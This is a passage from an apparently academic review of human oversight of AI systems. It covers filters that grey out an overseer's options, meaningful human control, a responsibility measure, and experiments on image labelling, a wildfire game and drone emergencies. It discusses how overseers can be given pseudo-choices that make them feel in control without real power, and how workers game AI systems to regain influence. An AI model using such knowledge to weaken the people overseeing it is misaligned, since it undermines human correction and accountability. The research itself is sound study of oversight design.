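- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
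- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and to carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role, above all the wish to prevent harm.

An overseer lacks self-control if she is drunk, exhausted or having a seizure. The job can also undermine self-control, for example if watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't keep her mind on it. Overseers can act quickly without losing self-control, so a worker who presses the stop button on reflex still counts as having it. An overseer can have all the power and knowledge he needs but lack fitting intentions, as when a racist who oversees university admissions overrules the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

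How much power and knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and the term is deliberately vague. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that recommends applicants, being able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem may be enough.

On this account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, which is why Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who can choose only among options that make no useful difference to the outcome lacks causal power. Because effectiveness and responsibility both require causal power, she is neither effective nor responsible, however alert and well-meaning she is. Faas and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-choices" and attribute the argument to Sterz and colleagues.

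Whether a difference between options is useful depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose every button crashes the drone, but one crashes it into a hedge and another onto a motorway. The overseer has a pseudo-choice about whether the drone crashes, but a real choice about whether anybody dies. An investigator who records only "crash" would miss the real choice.

The argument also depends on rejecting Frankfurt's view of responsibility. An overseer might have only one button, for the right action, and software that will carry out that action whether or not she clicks. She clicks because she has worked out that the action is right. If Frankfurt is correct, she is responsible for a good decision. She also means well, but she couldn't have stopped the software if the action had been wrong. Sterz and colleagues rule out an overseer who is responsible and well-intentioned but ineffective,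 because their definition of responsibility includes the power to change things. Yet they explain self-control as guidance control, which doesn't require that power.

This dispute matters less for the practical conclusion than it may seem. An overseer installed to prevent harm needs causal power, whatever philosophers decide about praise and blame. If she is there to take responsibility, a pseudo-choice is a weak basis for it, because even Frankfurt would excuse her if she clicked only because no other option worked.

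Removing options could also weaken her intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. It also links causal power to motivation, since people who identify with the role see their contribution as meaningful. An overseer who notices that the software leaves her nothing to decide may reasonably conclude that her contribution is not meaningful.

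### Control that somebody exercised earlier

So far, control has meant the overseer's control at the moment of the emergency. But someone exercised control earlier by deciding to install the filter, and someone else may have done so by agreeing to work with it. The idea of **meaningful human control**, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons, allows for this earlier control. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea two necessary conditions.

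The **tracking** condition requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A filter that picks "land immediately" whether or not there are cars underneath doesn't track the most important reason against landing. An overseer who sees the cars could correct the filter's choice, but a hard block prevents her from doing so. A filter that reliably steers the drone away from people tracks that reason better than a bored overseer does. A restriction can therefore improve or damage tracking, depending on how good the filter is.

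The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects. An engineer who understands the filter thoroughly could satisfy the condition even if the overseer has no idea how it works.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, stresses that people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it. In automated driving, vehicle designers, regulators and society at large can exert control from a distance. He also describes a military version called "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines a weapon system to an operational box. An option filter, unlike this box, also confines the person who is supposed to correct the machine. Even if the engineer who designs the filter has real control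 over the system, that doesn't give the overseer control.

The earlier control makes someone other than the overseer responsible. An engineer who sets the coverage at 95% knows that the right action will be missing from the overseer's list in about 20 of every 400 emergencies, but she can't know which 20. Some philosophers hold that a person is responsible only if she foresaw exactly the kind of event that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw that someone might be harmed. The engineer's knowledge of the error rate is enough to meet the more lenient requirement. The case for holding her responsible is weaker if she tested the filter only in clear weather and the crash happened in fog, unless the lack of testing was her fault.

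An overseer's earlier choices can also make her responsible. Many defenders of alternative possibilities accept that a man who becomes violent when drunk is to blame for a punch he couldn't hold back, provided that he could have chosen not to drink. Similarly, an overseer who agreed to work with the filter might be responsible for a crash she couldn't prevent. But she must have been free to refuse, and she must have known roughly how often the filter removes the right action. A new employee who hears about the filter on her first morning probably meets neither condition. A senior controller who helped to set the coverage may meet both, and so may an overseer who has watched the filter fail in fog for months without reporting it.

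Several parties can be responsible for the same crash. Sterz and colleagues hold that if the overseer and the company that deploys the system both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk, both are responsible for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. Saghafian and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that it often is not, because human operators remain responsible for the consequences even as their involvement and understanding shrink. The term "moral crumple zone" describes the position of a person who takes the blame for a failure she could hardly influence.

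### Measuring the overseer's share

To say that responsibility should be in proportion to control, one needs some measure of control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose the general form of the ratio they later used for a person working with an alarm:

responsibility = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally carries out, and H again stands for entropy. H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for somebody who knows everything the automation has measured, concluded and selected. In the model, this uncertainty counts as the human's contribution because the automation doesn't account for it.

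Suppose the drone carries out each of the six actions equally often over many emergencies. In each emergency, the filter leaves k buttons, not always the same ones, and the overseer is equally likely to click any of them. The uncertainty about k equally likely actions is log₂ k bits, so her share is log₂ k / log₂ 6.

| Buttons left | Uncertainty that remains, in bits | Overseer's share |
|---|---|---|
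| 6 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the number of buttons by a third, from six to four, lowers the overseer's share of responsibility by less than a quarter. Halving the number of buttons always lowers that share by 0.39, whether from six to three or from two to one.

Like the ratio for alarms, this ratio does not measure how well the overseer chooses. The overseer in the table clicks at random. Suppose instead that in 80% of cases she clicks whichever of the two remaining buttons the software rates higher, and that all six actions still come up equally often. Her share falls from 0.39 to 0.28. If the button the software rates higher is usually the right one, she chooses better than the random overseer but has a lower share.

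The measure also can't detect a pseudo-choice, because Z is the action rather than its result. Her share is still 0.39 when both buttons lead to a crash. Detecting a pseudo-choice would require redefining Z as whether the drone crashes.

Permanent restrictions cause a different problem. If the designers permanently remove the same four buttons, the drone only ever carries out two actions. H(Z) is then 1 bit, the remaining uncertainty is also 1 bit, and her share returns to 1.00. The formula compares her influence with the range of actions the system actually takes, so it does not count options the designers have permanently removed. Counting such restrictions requires a longer list of actions for comparison, such as the six in the table.

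Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system in which a person and a machine each judge whether an object is a target. The result depends mainly on how well each can tell targets from other objects, which they measure as sensitivity. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, a rational person relies on it so much that her share of the responsibility falls below 20%, even though she always makes the final decision. Her share is between 40% and 60% if both are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if both are equally poor, since she then gains little from using the machine's judgments. Poor equipment thus gives her a larger share of the responsibility. This fairly describes her influence, but it does not justify installing poor equipment.

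In the same model, the person's share of responsibility does not depend on whether the machine waits for her approval or goes ahead unless she stops it, because the information is the same. This holds only because the model ignores time. With a seven-second limit, an overseer who is still thinking when time runs out has blocked the action if the machine needs her approval, but permitted it if the machine goes ahead by default.

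The model also assumes that the system behaves consistently. In the weapon example, it further assumes that the person is rational and knows how well the machine performs. When Douer and Meyer later tested people, participants' measured influence and sense of responsibility both rose with the model's theoretical value.

The score is an average, so an investigator of a single crash needs a different measure. Douer and Meyer describe an older model that covers single events. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would have made her action decisive. If the overseer had the right button and clicked the wrong one, N is 0 and she scores 1. If the filter had removed the only safe action, N is 1, because the filter would have had to leave that action in, and she scores 1/2, which seems high for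 someone who could not have prevented the crash.

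## Experiments on accuracy when people must choose from a shortened list

Experiments can measure how much better people choose from a shorter list and how often the software leaves out the right answer, if the software makes real mistakes.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay study participants, and asked them to name the object in a picture. Each of the 1,200 pictures showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck, under enough visual noise to make it hard to recognise. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time. The image-recognition software that produced the shortened lists was right 84.8% of the time on its own.

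The participants made 194,407 choices across 19,200 pairs of a picture and a list, or 16 lists per picture. Each longer list for a picture contained all the labels on the shorter ones. Because the pairs included every list that the software could produce at any coverage, the experimenters could calculate the accuracy at each coverage without recruiting new people.

In the strict version, a hard block, participants could choose only a label on the list. A participant who saw an elephant but had only "bear" and "dog" to choose from had to give an answer she knew was wrong. The lenient version, a soft block, encouraged participants to choose from the list but let them pick any other label through an "Other" option.

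### Why the hard block did better

The strict version led to more correct answers at every coverage a designer would seriously consider. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show this result as two curves and give no single figure for the size of the difference.

The two curves meet at very low coverage because the software often finds no label that scores well enough to go on the list. Participants then got all 16 labels in both versions, so even the strict version did not always restrict their choice. The operator of a drone could apply the same rule by re-enabling all six buttons whenever the filter rates no action as safe.

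Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the lead by pointing to the count discussed earlier, in which people using the lenient version failed on lists with the correct label more often than they succeeded on lists without it. This count includes failures that would also have happened under a hard block, and high coverage skews the comparison. At 95% coverage, only 50 of 1,000 lists omit the correct label, so people can succeed on at most 50 such lists. If they fail on 6% of the other 950, those 57 failures outnumber the successes even if people choose correctly every time the label is missing.

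The accuracy curves are better evidence. Both versions used the same pictures and lists. In the strict version, nobody could be right when the correct label was missing, so it could be more accurate overall only if people did better when the label was on the list. That gain also had to outweigh the correct answers people gave in the lenient version when the label was missing. The most likely explanation is that "Other" led some people to reject lists that contained the right answer, and that this lost more correct answers than the option added.

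This need not hold for every overseer. The participants were worse at the task than the software, and they had little time to learn when its lists were unreliable. A radiologist who has worked with the same software for a year may know quite well when to distrust it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants "experts", but they use the word only to mean the human who makes the choice, and they recommend further studies with professionals such as doctors. They note that such studies would be expensive, and their own cost £7,150 without any professionals.

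### Shorter lists and harder pictures

The same study tested whether people choose better from shorter lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the pictures by difficulty and the participants by ability, and looked only at lists that contained the correct label. Participants did better with shorter lists, except on pictures so easy that people nearly always chose correctly anyway. This was true of both the more able and the less able half. The result supports interventional monotonicity, the assumption that a shorter list does not lower average success as long as the right answer stays on it. The study tested groups of pictures because it had too few answers per picture to test each one separately, so a shorter list may still have confused people about some pictures.

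The experimenters also compared two ways of choosing the coverage: their own search, which learns from the choices people make from the lists, and an older method, which predicts those choices with a mathematical model. The search found settings with clearly higher accuracy. An operator who wants to shorten an overseer's list should therefore watch people use the shorter list before fixing its coverage.

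The search relies on counterfactual monotonicity, which nobody can test directly. As an indirect check, the experimenters shuffled the right and wrong answers among the lists for each picture, so that shorter lists no longer helped in the usual way. The search still found a setting whose accuracy was 3.8% below the best available.

De Toni and colleagues used computer simulation to estimate how the benefit changes with the difficulty of the task. Their simulated person chooses from lists produced by the conformal method described earlier, and makes the same kinds of mistakes as people who had labelled the pictures without help. For example, suppose people who see a noisy picture of a dog answer "dog" 60% of the time, "bear" 20% of the time and something else 20% of the time. If the list contains only "dog" and "bear", the simulated person answers "dog" in 60/80, or 75%, of cases.

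| Noise level | Person alone | Software alone | Simulated person with a shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% |

The study with real participants used pictures at noise level 110. From the least noisy pictures to the noisiest, the gain in accuracy over the person alone rises from about 6 percentage points to about 26, while the gain over the software alone stays between 5 and 7 points. People who find the task hard therefore benefit greatly from the list, but mostly because the software is much better at the task than they are.

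These figures are probably somewhat too high. For each noise level, De Toni and colleagues report the coverage that gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures themselves, but an operator has to choose the coverage beforehand. The simulated person also can't be confused or made suspicious by a short list, because the simulation is based only on the mistakes people make without one. In their work on counterfactual harm, Straitouri and colleagues compared a similar simulation with the choices real participants made from the lists. The accuracy figures differed, but they rose and fell in the same way as the lists changed. The pattern in the table is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

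De Toni and colleagues also simulated lists that take account of which options a person tends to confuse. In one artificial task, these lists were longer on average than the conformal lists, but two to three times less likely to contain both the correct answer and the wrong answer the person most often mistakes for it. How hard it is to choose from a list therefore depends on which options it contains as well as how many.

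On the pictures, avoiding such pairs raised accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.5% at noise level 110. It helped more in an artificial task with a much weaker person, who was right 38.2% of the time alone, while the software was right about 70% of the time. This person reached 71.4% with the conformal lists, hardly better than letting the software decide, and 78.2% with the tailored lists. A stronger person, who was right 69.3% of the time alone, reached 79.9% with conformal lists and 82.4% with tailored ones. In these simulations, though, the software had an exact model of the person's mistakes, which no operator has for a real overseer.

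### Right answers that the list takes away

Straitouri and colleagues estimated how often a shortened list takes away a correct answer (counterfactual harm), using answers that real people had given with all 16 labels available. They first used 32,431 answers from 145 people. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. At noise level 110, the most accurate settings, with accuracy simulated as before, caused harm in close to 1% of cases. These settings met a harm limit of 5% but not one of 1%, so a designer who insisted on 1% had to accept lower accuracy. On the less noisy pictures, there was almost no conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

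Straitouri and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the 194,407 choices from the study of strict and lenient lists, which let them measure accuracy from what people actually chose. Again, every shortened list did some harm, and the least harmful settings were not the most accurate.

The simulation by De Toni and colleagues allows a rough comparison of harm and benefit. At noise level 110, the shortened lists raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. If the lists also turned right answers into wrong ones in 1% of cases, they must have turned wrong answers into right ones in about 15.8%. For 10,000 patients, the lists would then correct about 1,580 diagnoses and cause 100 wrong ones. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off, but the 100 patients would have good reason to complain, as would a doctor held responsible for their treatment.

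The 1% is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out any harm from lists that contain the right answer but confuse people. The estimate also doesn't break the harm down by group, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that a limit on the average could still allow large differences between demographic groups. For example, software that recognises a disease less well on dark skin might leave it off the list mostly for patients with dark skin. To prevent this, a hospital would have to measure the harm separately for each group, which requires enough past cases from each.

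Small samples make it difficult to keep to a strict limit. Straitouri and colleagues normally used a tenth of the pictures, about 120, to set the limit. Their method often excluded settings that were safe enough, because its estimate of the harm was imprecise. It excluded fewer of these safe settings when it had more pictures. A hospital with only a few records of a rare disease would have the same problem, and would have to show its doctors longer lists than they needed.

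As evidence about professionals, Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that uses pictures and patient histories to suggest a set of possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is encouraging for the use of lists in medicine, but it does not show that restricting doctors to the list would have worked as well, because a tool that suggests conditions need not stop a doctor from choosing another one.

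### The wildfire game

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez co-wrote all four papers, and three of them use the same collection of pictures. In the fourth, Straitouri and colleagues tested shortened lists on a different task, a firefighting game in which each choice changes the next situation. They recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, who played 16,000 rounds in total.

The player sees a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step she clicks one burning tile to put it out. Every tile still burning may then set fire to its healthy neighbours, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. A burning tile goes out by itself after three steps if the player doesn't click it. Burnt tiles never recover, so the aim is to stop the fire from spreading. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

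The game faded the burning tiles that the software had ruled out, and players could not click them. As with the drone's grey buttons, players could still see which fires they were not allowed to fight. The software had learned to score tiles by playing 150,000 simulated games, and it kept the best-scoring tile and any others whose scores were within about ε of the best.

Players did best when ε was about 0.1, which mostly limited their choice to tiles that the software rated almost equally. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who could click any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than that of the software playing alone.

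These percentages are easy to misread because all the rewards are negative. At each step the player loses one point for every tile that catches fire, with later losses counting slightly less. A reward that is 29.65% higher therefore means a loss that is 29.65% smaller. If an unaided player lost 40 tiles, the software alone would lose about 28.8, and a player with the shortened list about 28.1. That player would have about 72 healthy tiles left instead of 60, an increase of only 20%.

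The software playing alone achieves about 94% of the improvement over unaided people, whatever the starting figure. The person's choices add the rest, about two-thirds of a tile per game in the example. Straitouri and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but it would hardly justify paying a person to make the choices. They also seem to have picked the best value of ε from the same games in which they measured its advantage, which tends to overstate the advantage it would have in new games.

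The small gain is still interesting because the person played much worse than the software when each played alone. The narrow limit let her correct some of the software's small errors but kept her from making large ones. This worked because the software rarely made large errors.

In the experiments with real participants, the software was more accurate than the people it restricted. But many organisations install an overseer because they expect her to recognise situations that the software handles badly. A narrow list is less likely to help her in those situations. The simulation at noise level 80 suggests that a shortened list can still help when the person and the software are equally accurate, as long as they make different mistakes.

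Both tasks also had known answers. The experimenters knew what each picture showed, and they could replay the fire with different values of ε and count the healthy tiles. An operator needs comparable records to set the length of an overseer's list. A drone company can build a simulator, but it can't be sure its simulated emergencies will resemble the next real one. For decisions such as whom to admit to a university, even past cases have no agreed right answers, so the operator can't calculate coverage.

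In the wildfire study, the experimenters recorded the state of the forest, the tile each player clicked and the resulting reward. They paid the best tenth of players double, which gave players a reason to do well. But they don't report asking players how much control they felt they had, or how responsible they felt for the tiles that burned. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez don't report asking such questions in the picture study either. A player who saved more of the forest with most of the burning tiles faded may have felt that she was fighting the fire well, or that the software was doing the work and she was only clicking.

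## The drone oversight experiment

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues measured accuracy, sense of control and sense of responsibility in the same people, unlike the picture and wildfire studies. Each participant had one, two, four or six working buttons for the whole session.

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific and analysed data from 274. They left out four who didn't want their data used and two who had technical problems. The participants were aged 18 to 71 and presumably had little experience of flying drones. The median session lasted 40 minutes, and each participant received £6.32.

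### What the participants did

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying on its own, and every video ended in an emergency. Some emergencies came from the weather, such as fog or wind above a threshold that participants didn't know. In others a propeller failed, the battery ran low or the drone came too close to an obstacle. Participants then had seven seconds to choose a button.

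After each decision, participants explained in writing which information they had used, why the other actions were less suitable and whether they would have liked to choose a different one. The program then showed them that they had saved the drone, or why it had crashed. After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth rounds, they also rated statements about the task on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

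In the first nine rounds, only one of the six actions saved the drone, and its button always worked. For participants with two or four working buttons, the researchers also left the buttons working for the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study with the same videos. The simulated AI therefore greyed out actions that few people would have picked anyway. This design makes the two-button choice harder than it looks, because it pairs the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, and it probably also makes the restriction less annoying.

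In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. The researchers wanted each participant to experience at least one crash so that they could ask how responsible she felt for it.

### Accuracy and speed

Participants with one working button saved the drone almost every time in the first nine rounds. They could fail only by letting the seven seconds run out or by ignoring the button on purpose. They were faster and more accurate than each of the other three groups. The table gives the main results, averaged over the session.

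| Measure | H | Share of variation | How participants with one option differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 128.88 | 47% | higher than with two, four or six |
| Felt autonomy | 38.35 | 14% | lower than with two, four or six |
| Task load | 30.71 | 11% | lower than with four or six |
| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% | shorter than with two, four or six |
| Meaningfulness | 15.52 | 6% | lower than with two or six |

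H comes from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants on a measure and checks whether the groups' ranks differ more than chance would explain. With four groups, chance produces an H above 7.8 only about 5% of the time. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks that is associated with the number of options. By this measure, the restriction changed what participants achieved much more than how they felt about it.

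The accuracy result depends on the software having made no mistakes in those nine rounds. As Faas and colleagues acknowledge, people also tend to follow wrong recommendations, so the benefit would be less clear with software that sometimes makes mistakes. Every list included the right option (100% coverage), so the experiment measured only how often people chose it.

They didn't do so very often. The paper shows typical accuracy only as box plots, but its regression model allows an estimate for each group that had a real choice:

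| Working buttons | First round | Fifth round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 49% | 70% | 62% |
| Four | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| Six | 33% | 50% | 61% |

These figures come from rounded coefficients, so they could be off by a few points. The later columns may also be averages over several rounds. Still, participants with two buttons started at about chance. If they averaged around 62%, a filter that left one button would have needed to leave the right one in only 62% of emergencies to match them. Participants with a single button did so much better partly because the task was hard for beginners.

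Faas and colleagues compared the groups in pairs over all nine rounds and found no significant difference in accuracy among those with two, four and six options. The abstract of the later version, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), accordingly reports that only the extreme restriction to one action improved performance. In the 2024 paper's regression, however, participants with six options were 15 to 16 percentage points less accurate in the first round than those with two, a statistically significant difference. The gap was about 20 points in the fifth round and had nearly closed by the ninth.

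Both analyses can be correct. The pairwise tests average over the session, including the later rounds when the groups performed alike, and use a stricter threshold because there are six pairs to compare. The regression tests single moments without such a correction, so its result is only suggestive.

If the early gap is real, a filter that removes four bad options could considerably help the overseer of a reliable drone. Participants faced ten emergencies in 40 minutes and heard after each one what they had done wrong, so they could learn which actions to rule out. An overseer of a reliable drone may wait months for her first emergency and just as long for her second, so the first round is a better guide to her performance than the ninth.

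The time savings were modest. In the regression model, participants with one button took an average of 2.9 seconds at the ninth round, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 seconds for the others. Those with one button may still have needed almost three seconds because they were checking the greyed-out buttons or considering whether to click at all.

### Autonomy and meaning

The interest in how overseers feel comes from **self-determination theory**, a psychological theory of motivation which holds that people have three basic needs: autonomy (having choices and initiating one's own actions), competence (meeting suitable challenges and getting results) and relatedness (belonging with other people). A job that meets these needs should keep people motivated and well. Faas and colleagues combine the theory with the SMART model of work design, which lists five features of good work: stimulation, mastery,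 autonomy, relations with others and tolerable demands. According to the model, control over decisions makes work feel autonomous and therefore meaningful, which makes people more motivated and satisfied in the long run.

This matters for safety as well as comfort. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter customers' data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to regain some influence over the outcome. An overseer who resents a hard block may also find a way round it that its designers never tested.

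To measure felt autonomy, the researchers averaged two ratings. One asked whether the available actions restricted participants so much that they could hardly make their own decisions, with the scale reversed, and the other whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes. The first item comes close to asking participants whether the experimenters had restricted them, so some drop among participants with one button was to be expected. The drop was nevertheless small, as these averages from the regression model show:

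| Working buttons | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

After nine rounds in which they could only click the one button or let the drone crash, participants with one option still gave ratings slightly on the autonomous side of 4, the scale's midpoint. They may have felt that they were deciding each time whether to accept the software's choice. It may also have helped that the software's choice kept working.

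In the first round, none of the differences from the one-button group was significant. By the fifth, the gap had grown to 0.99 points for two options, 0.67 for four and 0.95 for six. Faas and colleagues conclude that the effect of restriction increased over time. This holds when the first round is compared with the later ones, but the gap did not keep growing. For two options it shrank to 0.64 in the ninth round and 0.51 in the tenth, and neither figure differs significantly from the 0.31 in the first. Most of the change came early, perhaps because participants with one button needed a few rounds to realise that they would not be given more options.

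Participants' ratings of how important and meaningful their work was show a steadier trend. In the first round, the groups' averages were all between about 5.0 and 5.3. By the last round, the one-button group's average had fallen from 4.96 to 4.53, while the other groups' averages had risen slightly. The gap between the one-button and six-button groups grew with every questionnaire, from 0.31 to 0.85, which fits the idea that people gradually notice how little they contribute.

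Faas and colleagues found no difference in motivation between the groups. However, they measured motivation with a single statement about having fun, and participants used the system for only about ten minutes in total. The work-design theory mainly predicts long-term effects, so this result is weak evidence against it. A person can enjoy a short online game that gives them few choices and still come to hate the same task as a full-time job.

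Removing buttons is only one of the things that make oversight feel pointless. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test, although they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical errors or check that it had graded borderline cases fairly. Nobody restricted their options, but they lacked a way to spend their time where their judgment could make a difference. A well-designed filter might even help by settling the easy cases for them.

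### Whether feeling autonomous improves decisions

Among participants with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous saved more drones. Each additional point on the autonomy scale was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy, after controlling for the number of options and the round. Faas and colleagues think this supports the view that felt autonomy can contribute to performance.

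Saving or crashing the drone could easily have affected how much autonomy participants felt, rather than the reverse. Participants learned the outcome before they answered the questionnaire, and someone who has just crashed is less likely to agree that she can prevent crashes independently. The tenth round, in which the crash was unavoidable, gives some support to this explanation. The buttons stayed the same, but average felt autonomy dropped after the crash in all four groups, though only trivially in the group with four buttons.

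Even if the association between felt autonomy and accuracy were entirely causal, the effect would be small compared with the benefit of perfect software. A gap of 0.9 points in felt autonomy would change accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, while removing the last wrong option raised it by at least 30 at each measurement. With fallible software, the balance could shift, because the restriction would improve accuracy less and an engaged overseer would have more to contribute.

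Participants who found the task more meaningful or more fun took slightly longer to decide, by about a tenth of a second or less for each point on the scale. They may have thought harder, but Faas and colleagues point out that the others may have just wanted to finish the experiment quickly.

### Is some choice enough?

Faas and colleagues found no clear differences between two, four and six options. They cautiously suggest that, as long as overseers have some choice, adding more may not make them feel more autonomous or find their work more meaningful. If so, a company could remove dangerous actions without making the job worse.

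Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. For example, participants with one button found the task significantly less meaningful than those with two or six, but not significantly less than those with four. It is more likely that the comparison with four missed the significance threshold by chance than that four buttons make the task no more meaningful than one, when both two and six do.

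This experiment was too small to show that two options are as good as six. To show that, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the real difference is almost certainly smaller. After the tenth round, felt autonomy was 0.43 points higher with six options than with two. The standard error of that difference is probably about 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The upper end is nearly as large as the gap of 0.94 between six options and one. The differences after the earlier rounds were smaller, between about −0.04 and 0.24, so two options may well have felt much like six until the drone crashed, which participants could not prevent.

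The choice of blocked actions also limits what the experiment shows. The filter mostly greyed out buttons that people would not have clicked, so participants with two options seldom had reason to miss the other four. Overseers would probably feel differently if the filter greyed out the button they were about to click. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that blocking actions few people want only slightly reduces how autonomous overseers feel. This finding is still useful because many real safety rules block only actions that no sensible operator would choose.

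Participants with four or six options also reported a higher task load than those with one, and Faas and colleagues suggest that too much choice could leave people feeling unable to decide well. The experiment included neither expert drone pilots nor people trained specifically as overseers, but the researchers expect the pilots to mind a restriction more than the overseers, who may be used to intervening only at certain moments.

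The largest gap in the evidence is that the software never removed an action that would have saved the drone. A hard block does harm when it stops someone from taking such an action, and that experience might change their trust, felt autonomy and felt responsibility. Faas and colleagues left this case out because they didn't want participants to lose trust in the recommendations. This kept the comparison between groups clean, but loss of trust is one of the effects an operator would most want to know about.

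### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

After the tenth round, participants rated how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with one working button felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups mostly did not differ from one another. The entropy measure described earlier would give participants with six, four, two and one options shares of 1.00, 0.77, 0.39 and 0. Participants' ratings did not follow that gradual decline and dropped only when they had a single option.

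In the tenth round, however, no participant could influence whether the drone crashed. Participants with six buttons could choose only how it crashed, yet they felt more responsible than participants with one button. On the causal account of responsibility, they were no more responsible, so the one-button group's lower ratings were more accurate.

Their error was partly excusable. One action had worked in each of the previous nine rounds, so it was reasonable to assume that one would work again. An unavoidable crash also looked to them much like one caused by a wrong choice.

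The groups also had different experiences before the tenth round. Going by the accuracy estimates, participants with a choice had probably crashed three to five times already, and the program had told them why each time. Many would have seen the last crash as another mistake of their own. Participants with one button had hardly crashed before, and the tenth round was the first time that following the software led to a crash, which gave them a good reason to look for a cause other than themselves. The difference in felt responsibility may come partly from these earlier rounds, not just from the number of buttons. Researchers could separate the two effects by moving the unavoidable crash to the first round for some participants.

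Participants also rated how responsible the software and its developer were. If people with one button blamed the software more, the restriction may have shifted responsibility from the person to the machine. If they blamed nobody else more, some of the felt responsibility has disappeared, which is worse for an organisation that wants someone to feel answerable. The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports a difference. The counts of rejected decisions also add up to 50, although the text gives 44. Neither inconsistency concerns participants' ratings of their own responsibility, but the claim that ratings of the software did not differ is unreliable.

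All these ratings come from people who had crashed a simulated drone on their own computer, where nobody was hurt and no employer would investigate. Faas and colleagues mention the lack of real consequences as a limitation. Real harm could make overseers feel more responsible even when only one button was available, since they did click it. It could also give them a stronger motive to point out that the other four or five buttons were greyed out.

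### Pseudo-choices and the overseer with one button

Faas and colleagues recognize that a company could abuse their result. If a little choice is enough to make overseers feel autonomous, the company could offer them pseudo-choices, or let them adjust the system in ways that have almost no practical effect. The overseers would be content but have no more power to prevent harm than before.

The tenth round offers some evidence that this could work. Participants with two, four or six buttons had only pseudo-choices about the crash, yet they felt more responsible for it than participants with one button did. Felt autonomy with four or six buttons also stayed close to 4.8 after that round. Their earlier choices had been real, so the experiment does not show that dummy buttons would fool people from the start. It does suggest that an overseer's sense of control is a poor test of whether she has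 any. An employer might get an overseer to accept the blame more readily by adding a useless second button, and a regulator who only asked her how she felt about the job would not notice.

Some overseers can only approve a recommendation or ignore it. Faas and colleagues ask "why even have a human overseer in such situations?" and give a mainly legal answer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and they expect some companies to meet that requirement with a person who does little more than approve the software's recommendations, though they note that the legal position is still uncertain.

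Overseers who could take only one action contributed nothing to safety in the experiment. Software that carried out that action automatically would have saved every drone in the first nine rounds, while the humans could only add delays and miss deadlines. These overseers also found their work less meaningful than most of the others did and felt less responsible when it went wrong, so they were of little use for accountability too.

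The case for keeping the human overseer is stronger when the software sometimes errs and ignoring it is safe, as with the hovering drone. Her refusal could then prevent an accident, and she would have a reason to watch the camera. In the experiment, refusing always led to a crash, so participants with one button could never prevent an accident by refusing.

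## Laboratory studies of felt control and the number of options

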